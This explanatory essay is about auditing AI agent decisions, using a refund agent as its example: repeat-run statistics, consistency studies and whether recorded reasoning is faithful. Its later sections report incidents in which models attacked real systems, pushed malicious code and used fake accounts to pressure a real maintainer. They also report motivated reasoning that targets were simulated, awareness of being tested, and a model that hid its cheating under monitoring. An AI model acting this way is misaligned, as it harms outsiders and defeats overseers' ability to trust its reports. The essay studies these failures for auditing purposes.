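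The proof assumes that the trace doesn't contain the model's probabilities. If the harness stores the probabilities of the actions not chosen, one record could show that a refund had only a 70% chance, so they are worth storing where the provider releases them. They are less useful if the model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written "an exception seems fair", the probability of a refund may be close to 100%, even though the model might have reasoned differently in another run.

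### The most that one trace can show

The proof rules out certainty, but one trace can still be weak evidence. Agent B always refunds and Agent A does so 70% of the time, so a refund slightly favours Agent B. Xu gives an exact limit on how much any reader can get from a single trace:

`balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2`

Balanced accuracy is the average of the rate at which the reader clears sound systems and the rate at which the reader flags faulty ones. Guessing scores 50%. TV is the total variation distance between the traces that the two systems produce. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of traces, between the probability that one system's trace falls in the set and the probability that the other's does. TV is 0 if both systems produce each trace equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same trace.

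To prove this, let S be the set of traces that the reader clears. The balanced accuracy is then [P(S | sound) + 1 − P(S | faulty)]/2, which equals 1/2 plus half the difference between the two probabilities. By definition, that difference is at most TV.

Agents A and B differ most in their probability of producing a refund trace, which is 0.7 for A and 1 for B. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0.3, and no reader can be right more than 65% of the time. A reader reaches that limit by calling the agent consistent when the trace shows a refund and inconsistent otherwise.

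Even this assumes that the reader knows a consistent agent would refund. Suppose instead that a consistent agent has a 70% chance of being one that always refunds, a 25% chance of being one that always escalates and a 5% chance of being one that always refuses. In a single trace, each action is then equally likely whether the trace comes from a consistent agent or from Agent A, so TV is 0 and the reader can only guess. More runs of the same case quickly improve the reader's odds of guessing correctly.

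| Runs of the same case | Chance that Agent A makes the same decision every time | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 72.3% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 98.6% |

These figures are for an agent that varies a lot. An agent that departed from its usual decision 1% of the time would make ten identical decisions in a row about 90% of the time, and the best possible accuracy after ten runs would be only 55%.

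Xu also measured how close real monitors come to the limit. Nine language models each read a customer's request for a personal detail, along with the reply, and judged whether the detail belonged to that customer or had leaked from another customer's account. Xu controlled TV by varying how often a leaked detail was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address.

At a TV of 0, all nine models scored at chance, the best possible result. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Telling seven of the models to check whether the detail was of the right type raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may come closer to the limit, but none can exceed it.

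### An imagined second run

The officer might ask a capable model to read the refund trace and predict what the agent would do if it ran again. Xu tested this approach on cases where a single trace contains no evidence either way.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4%, comparing it with an imagined second run |
| One trace and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |

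The imagined run was useless because the models mostly repeated the detail they had already seen. Their predictions matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, while random guesses among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the case, they did so only 12.6% of the time, even though it was always the right answer.

Pandey and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In their test, a scheduling assistant offered different slots in two runs, even though the same slots were free and only the private reason for a busy slot differed. Nine models judged ten versions of this case three times each. When they saw one action at a time, eight approved everything and the ninth blocked something in 3 of 30 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem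 in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17.

An auditor who compares runs should compare decisions and ignore wording. In Xu's tests, monitors that had to look for any difference flagged 75.7% of harmless cases, while monitors that compared only the requested detail flagged 0.9%. Pandey and colleagues at first mistook a difference in Claude Sonnet 4.6's wording for a leak. Their software had counted a word that the model phrased differently in the two conditions, although the slots on offer were identical. For the refund, the officer should compare the action, the amount and the order number.

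### How many repeats are enough

Suppose the officer sends the saved refund prompt to the model ten times and gets ten refunds. This is less reassuring than it looks. If the agent makes some other decision with probability d, the chance of n refunds in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ. The largest d that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

`d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

| Identical decisions in a row | Deviation rate still possible at 95% confidence |
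|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that decides ten refunds the same way might still decide differently in about one case in four. Pandey and colleagues likewise put Claude Sonnet 4.6's possible rate of forwarding a document to the wrong person at up to 26%, although it never did so in ten attempts. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

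Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many cases the shop handles. With 5,000 late returns a year, about 50 customers would get a different answer by chance.

Comparing two groups takes many more runs. Suppose the agent's true approval rate for late returns is 90% for loyal customers and 80% for new ones. A standard test needs about 200 runs in each group to detect the difference, assuming a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding the real one (the power). It would need about 900 runs per group if the rates were 85% and 80%, and about 25,000 if they were 81% and 80%.

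Xu proves a general version of this result. If the smallest difference worth finding is ε, the number of repeats needed in each condition grows as 1/ε², so a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. In the first table, the number grows only as 1/ε, because the agent is supposed to make the same decision every time and a single exception proves that it doesn't. When both groups already contain a mixture of decisions, no single run can prove that they differ, so the auditor needs enough runs to average out the random variation.

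All these figures assume that the runs are independent, and they describe only the cases the officer tested. Three hundred runs of the £180 prompt give a 1% bound for that prompt, but little information about a £90 order returned after 35 days. The officer could instead rerun 300 past late returns once each and compare each new decision with the original. This estimates how often the agent contradicts itself across the shop's actual cases, although a few cases could vary much more than the average.

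### How consistent current agents are

The measurements closest to the refund case come from *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), in which agents analysed simulated market data and gave a yes-or-no conclusion. When each of three commercial models was run three times on identical data, all three runs reached the same conclusion for 70% to 85% of the data sets, depending on the model. Any two runs disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. A smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, did much worse. On data with a weak real effect, its three runs agreed only 15% of the time, whereas three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. Each agreement figure is based on only 20 data sets, so the differences between the commercial models mean little.

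The broadest study is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates airline customer service. If a model succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency score for the task is

`(2p − 1)²`

The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In their example, an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts scores 0.04. They found low consistency in every model, and only a small improvement in overall reliability over 24 months. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

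The score can make an agent look more consistent than it is, because it counts only success and failure. If the right decision is to refund, an agent that refuses in one run and escalates in the next fails both times and still gets a perfect consistency score. The measure of how well agents handle rephrased requests compares total accuracy before and after the rephrasing, so an agent could change its answer on many tasks and still score well if as many answers became right as became wrong.

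Newer models are still inconsistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) reports five runs per task on two benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, each result was classed as a pass, partial or fail. Among the five models in the main test, the share of tasks whose class changed between runs ranged from 18% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the range was 27% to 42%. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks on its first run, but 21 of those passes did not hold in all five runs.

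Newer versions were not always more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 changed band on 38% of the professional tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5, but it varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench. Organizations should therefore measure an agent's consistency on their own cases and do so again after every upgrade.

Many benchmarks report pass^k, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. It falls quickly as k rises. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all of ten independent runs. But a low pass^k doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is inconsistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task in one group. An agent would get this result whether it failed every attempt or succeeded in two out of three.

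Two runs can also reach the same outcome by different routes. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The order of tool calls was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments the agents passed to the tools were less stable, with a similarity of 0.69, which fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. The models' closing messages were word-for-word identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

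Yagubyan found that agents with stable tool sequences were more often correct, while variation in the tools' arguments had no clear effect on success. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign, which may be true when the agent writes "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next, but would not be true of a refund tool, where the amount is an argument.

Models built for narrower tasks can be much more consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five models built only to choose between given answers, asking each the same 50 questions twice. Four gave the same answer both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. By the earlier formula, even with 50 matches out of 50, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

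*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which a model of this kind changed 2.9% of its verdicts at least once over five passes. Every change was on a borderline item, one for which the model's average probability was between 40% and 60%. The £180 refund is borderline too, so a high consistency score on ordinary returns would be little evidence that the agent handles it consistently. The officer should test returns just past the limit, with and without a favourable account note.

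### Repeats already in the archive

A shop with thousands of traces may argue that it doesn't need to rerun any cases, because similar ones come up every week. If 300 loyal customers returned orders after 31 to 45 days and the agent refunded all of them, that seems as good as running one case 300 times.

The archive is worth searching for pairs of cases that match on every fact the policy allows to count but got different decisions. One such pair is enough to show that the agent doesn't treat like cases alike. The officer can then send each of the two prompts to the model many times. If both produce the same mix of decisions, the original difference was probably due to chance. If the mixes differ, some difference between the prompts influenced the model, and the officer can use forks to look for it.

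The archive is less useful for showing that an agent is consistent. Two returns may match on the amount, the number of days and the customer's loyalty but differ in how the customer described the problem. The harness may have recorded some differences that nobody thought to compare, while others, such as an earlier phone call with staff, may be missing from the log. A gap in approval rates between two groups may also have an innocent explanation. If loyal customers explain faults better, the agent might approve more of their returns without giving any weight to loyalty.

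Past decisions may not be independent either, because the harness may have reused a stored one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a test that avoided this by bypassing the response cache. A model called Luna judged 82 items a second time and gave the same judgment on 71 of them. With the cache on, all 82 would have appeared to match.

Even fresh runs may not be fully independent of each other. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two separate campaigns with the same configuration. In the first, 25.3% of 87 tasks changed band over five runs. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks they reused in the second campaign would have changed band, but 23 did. They treat this as a sign that five runs are too few. Another possibility is that runs in the same campaign share temporary conditions, such as the load on the provider's servers. *ReliabilityBench* also warns that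 runs are often linked in ways that make the simple formula for repeated success inaccurate. It would be sensible to spread the 300 repeats over several weeks.

Some benchmark archives have the opposite bias. *Divergent Paths* includes customer-service tasks that each model ran 50 times from identical starting conditions, with both successes and failures. But the researchers first tried each task ten times and discarded those that always ended the same way. The remaining runs are useful for studying how runs diverge, but using them to estimate how often that happens would give a figure that is much too high.

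### Committing to a rule in advance

An organisation can avoid much of this sampling by fixing its decision rule beforehand and proving that each decision follows from it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues developed this idea in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article. It could work as follows for the shop's returns.

1. Before the rule takes effect, the shop writes it as a program, adds a long random value and publishes a hash of the two together. This commits the shop to the rule.
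2. For each return, the shop runs the program on the facts of the case and gives the customer the decision.
3. The shop also supplies a proof that the committed program produces this decision from those facts. With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check this without seeing the program or the customer's data.
4. If the rule involves chance, as a lottery does, the shop also commits to the source of its random numbers, so that it can't keep drawing until it likes the result.

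If every decision has a valid proof for the same committed rule, and the rule doesn't involve chance, two customers with the same facts must get the same answer. The auditor can therefore check each decision's proof instead of repeating a decision 300 times. The proofs don't show that the rule is fair or that the facts are right, and they don't cover refunds that the shop made outside the system.

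The method works well for a rule like "refund if the goods arrived within 30 days or are faulty", but much less well for a language model. The model's "rule" would consist of its billions of numerical weights, the instructions, the settings and the random numbers used for sampling. A provider could in principle commit to all of these and prove that each response followed from them, but a shop that rents a closed model can't do this alone.

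Even with such a proof, the model could give different answers in two similar cases, because their prompts would differ in names and phrasing. If the model samples with new random numbers for each case, identical prompts could also lead to different decisions, each with a valid proof.

The shop could use the model only to record whether the customer's message reports a fault, and let the committed program decide on the refund. The model might still classify the same message differently on two occasions, but the officer could test a yes-or-no answer much more easily than a whole run. The shop could no longer make exceptions unless it sent those cases to staff.

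The harness can also remove an influence without fixing the whole rule. Pandey and colleagues point out that if an agent produces its output only from information it is allowed to use, the output can't depend on anything else. If loyalty isn't supposed to count, the harness can leave the account note out of the prompt, and nobody has to run hundreds of forks to find out whether the note affects refunds. The harness would also have to handle messages in which customers mention that they have shopped there for years.

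## Whether the recorded reasons are the real reasons

Suppose the trace of the £180 refund shows that the model wrote, just before requesting the payment, "This is a valued customer, so an exception seems fair." The compliance officer could quote this sentence to the customer who got no refund and close the case, but it explains the refund only if it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision.

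A faithful reason can still be a bad one. If the model misread the policy, wrote down its misreading as the reason and paid because of it, the reason is wrong but faithful. If the model paid because the customer had threatened to post a bad review, but wrote only about loyalty, the reason is unfaithful, even though it might satisfy a manager.

### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

A record may hold three different texts that look like the agent's reason.

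| Text | Who writes it, and when | Could it have influenced the refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent's model, before it requests the refund | Yes |
| Provider's summary | Usually a second model, working from the full reasoning | No |
| Requested explanation | A model in a new call, after the refund | No |

The reasoning can influence the refund decision because a model generates each token from all the text before it, including its own. But the reasoning may leave out something that mattered, or justify a choice the model had in effect already made. A summary can add further errors. For example, it might omit the threatened review even if the full reasoning mentioned it.

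An explanation requested three weeks later is the weakest of these. The model reads the transcript and writes an account that fits it, much as an outside reader would. Anthropic asked for such explanations when it investigated the incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The answers changed with the wording of the question and the point at which the researchers interrupted the run. Shortly after one model had settled on a harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems, but it acknowledged this in almost none by the time it carried out the plan. The harness should therefore store any later explanation with the exact question and the point in the run at which it was asked, and label each recorded reason by the kind of text it is.

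### What immutability adds to a reason

If the harness saves the model's sentence at 14:02 and a witness receives the hash at 15:00, the officer knows that nobody rewrote the reason after the complaint arrived. This matters because a company under investigation has a motive to improve its story. But the model may have written a convenient reason rather than the true one, and the hash chain would protect that reason from changes too.

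A second recorder doesn't help either, because if the model itself wrote the misleading sentence, both copies will contain it.

### Experiments with planted hints

To test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, researchers usually add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the addition. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and this and similar biases cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

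Tamera Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer from there. On some tasks the answer usually changed, but on others it rarely did, which suggests that the reasoning had made little difference on those tasks.

Developers have since trained models to reason before answering, but this has not solved the problem. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

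The shop could run the same test on its account notes. Suppose it tests 200 late returns with and without the note, and adding the note changes 60 decisions from escalation to refund. If the agent mentions the note in its reasoning in 15 of those 60 cases, it also scores 25%. A careful tester would correct for decisions that changed only by chance.

These scores may understate how faithfully models report their reasoning on harder tasks. The evaluation organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything about them. When METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the models almost always worked them out in their visible reasoning.

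Choosing between a refund and an escalation is an easy decision in this sense. Esakkiraja and colleagues could often predict a model's choice to call a tool before it had written any reasoning. A trace is probably better evidence of how an agent calculated a partial refund over six steps than of why it decided to pay one. The omitted influence may also be hard to spot by reading the trace, since reasoning can carry the effect of a hint it never mentions, as in the experiment by Macar and colleagues.

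### A stated belief that hardly affected the actions

In 2026, Anthropic had to check whether a model's recorded reason was its real one. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, had attacked real systems during a security exercise while writing repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. In its first account, Anthropic accepted that belief as the explanation. In September, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

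The researchers first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that it was on the real internet. They showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had labelled incoming evidence this way only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers asked the separate instances directly, whereas nobody had raised the question during the run. But in most cases the model had raised it unasked in its reasoning, and in 72% of them it had described the result as part of the simulation.

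The researchers then changed the evidence and reran the model from a point just before it committed to the attack. With added signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged in 88% of reruns that the target might be real, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the attack in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

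The model's belief that it was in a simulation had some effect on its actions. Doubts about the simulation had not stopped it, but when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, it never continued by the same route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

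In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different reason, which was better supported by the evidence. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its stated assumption seems to have influenced what it did.

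### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it set agents a security challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff began reading that agent's activity within minutes and found that it had been acting against people outside the test. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they reviewed all the runs using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading.

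Nineteen unsanctioned actions were found in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

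Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the number of affected runs is a better measure of how often the model misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five. This rate applies only to an unusual test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed.

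The transcripts were good evidence of what the agents had done but much poorer evidence of what the model had understood. GitHub, which hosted the software project, could confirm that some of the activity had broken its rules, but the August report could not establish when the agent knew it was acting in the real world. AISI also had to consider what earlier tests might have hidden, and it scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

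The model's summary of its own work was a misleading part of the record. When a long run no longer fits in the prompt, the harness has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summary in this run referred to real people with words such as "persona" and "sim". The mistaken belief that they were not real became part of the input to every later step. An auditor who started reading after the summary would have found that belief presented as an established fact.

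### What the simulated replications added

Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, tested whether that belief explained the attack. They took the run at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code and rewrote the summary in neutral terms. They added up to 16 statements that made it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Another model invented the tool results, so no action reached the real internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

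When the researchers added about four statements of facts that made the attack wrong, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even all 16 statements had no visible effect on its actions, and it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

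Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

The experiment shows that an agent's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to how the same agent will act in the middle of a task. It does not show that Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm and lied about it. The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same run, so a model that answered correctly when asked may never have considered the question while it worked. In a further test, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every step of its continued attack, and it claimed more and more often that the maintainer was simulated.

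The models' justifications were also poor. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and looked for them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Most commonly, models inferred that an AI agent must be running the software project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Models also took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although the year was 2026.

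Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company. All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. Careless mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this evidence of "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks. They had no access to the training data, so that explanation is still a guess.

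The omissions matter to an auditor as much as the bad arguments. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. An auditor who searched the other runs' reasoning for signs that the agent had recognised the danger would have found nothing.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to this one case. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

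| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
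| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be difficult. If its reasons are roughly faithful, it might attack where the obstacles were lower, and an auditor with only a log of actions would have had no reason to suspect this. The researchers call these reasons only indicative, because many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

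### Where Anthropic's reading differs

Anthropic investigated the same incident with its own replays and published its findings on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report on both investigations, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13%. In replays from the middle or late stages of the attack, the model stopped by itself 2% of the time, and 5% of the time after edits showing that the developers were real.

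Timing probably explains why Anthropic saw a drop to 13% while AISI found that 16 added statements changed nothing. AISI made its additions when the model was about to submit the code and had already done much of the work, whereas Anthropic's most effective edits came before the attack began. Anthropic suggests that models acquire a kind of momentum. In its investigation of the earlier attack by Mythos 5, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing in the prompt, but only 40% of the time after three more steps.

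The early replays also show that the reasoning in a trace is sometimes a real cause of what follows, even in a model that elsewhere argues towards a convenient conclusion. Changing a thought early in the run prevented most of the attacks.

In Anthropic's replays, its newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, as it found in September that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

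AISI found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, and that the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a related measure, based on the models' internal activity, of the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice. That share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or by how much.

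Both explanations could be partly right, but AISI's caution seems more justified. Anthropic's training result concerns biased reasoning, and it does not show that the same models would hold back from an attack if they were sure nobody was testing them. AISI's measure also has a weakness, because it relies on what the models write. A model could suspect a test without writing that down, or mention the suspicion but hold back for some other reason.

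The reverse problem arises when a model writes that nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and still attempted the attack in about a third of them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excusing this as play-acting, because Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking a real person. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic from agents doing real work contained signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

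### What a deployer can read

Järviniemi and colleagues could study these reasons because they had access to each model's full reasoning. A company that rents a model usually gets much less of it. Bolin describes how OpenAI returns a short summary with an encrypted block, and Anthropic and Google also moved to summaries for their new models in 2025. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record every token of the reasoning.

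The design of the 100-scenario study shows that the researchers were reluctant to rely on summaries of the models' reasoning. They ran Mythos 5 and Opus 5 five times on each scenario with summarised reasoning, and used those runs only to count what the models did. To study the reasoning, they ran each scenario once more with the full text.

If the shop's record contains only a summary that doesn't mention the account note, the officer can't rule out that the model's full reasoning discussed it at length. The shop's contract could require its provider to keep the full reasoning for disputed decisions and release it to an auditor. Failing that, the officer can still test the agent's behaviour by running a fork without the note, which doesn't require access to the reasoning.

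### Why the reasons are worth recording

Recorded reasons may be unreliable, but without them the officer would often not know what to test. The refund prompt contains a policy, an order, an account note, a customer's message and several pages of instructions, and any of these could have changed the decision. If the recorded reason mentions a valued customer, the officer can start by testing the note. Nobody could have guessed from Opus 4.7's actions that it had taken a shared name as permission. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the reasoning they analysed, but say they could not have understood the incident without it.

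The officer can check some reasons against the rest of the trace. If the model wrote "I have checked the policy" but the trace contains no policy lookup and no policy text in the prompt, the statement is false, and the officer can show this without an experiment. Reasons that cite a date, an amount or an earlier approval can be checked the same way, and an ordinary program could do this for every refund.

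Testing other reasons requires changing the inputs. If loyalty was the reason, the agent should refund less often in forks without the account note. If it refunds in 28 of 40 forks with the note and 11 of 40 without it, the note clearly matters. That is consistent with the stated reason, although something unmentioned may also have mattered. If the figures were 28 and 27, the officer should not give loyalty as the explanation, even if the model stated it clearly.

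The shop should be careful about rewarding an agent for reasons that read well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that had been cheating on programming tasks, penalising it whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A vendor that trained the refund agent to give only reasons managers approve of might get the same result, and the officer would lose the leads that make the reasoning worth keeping.
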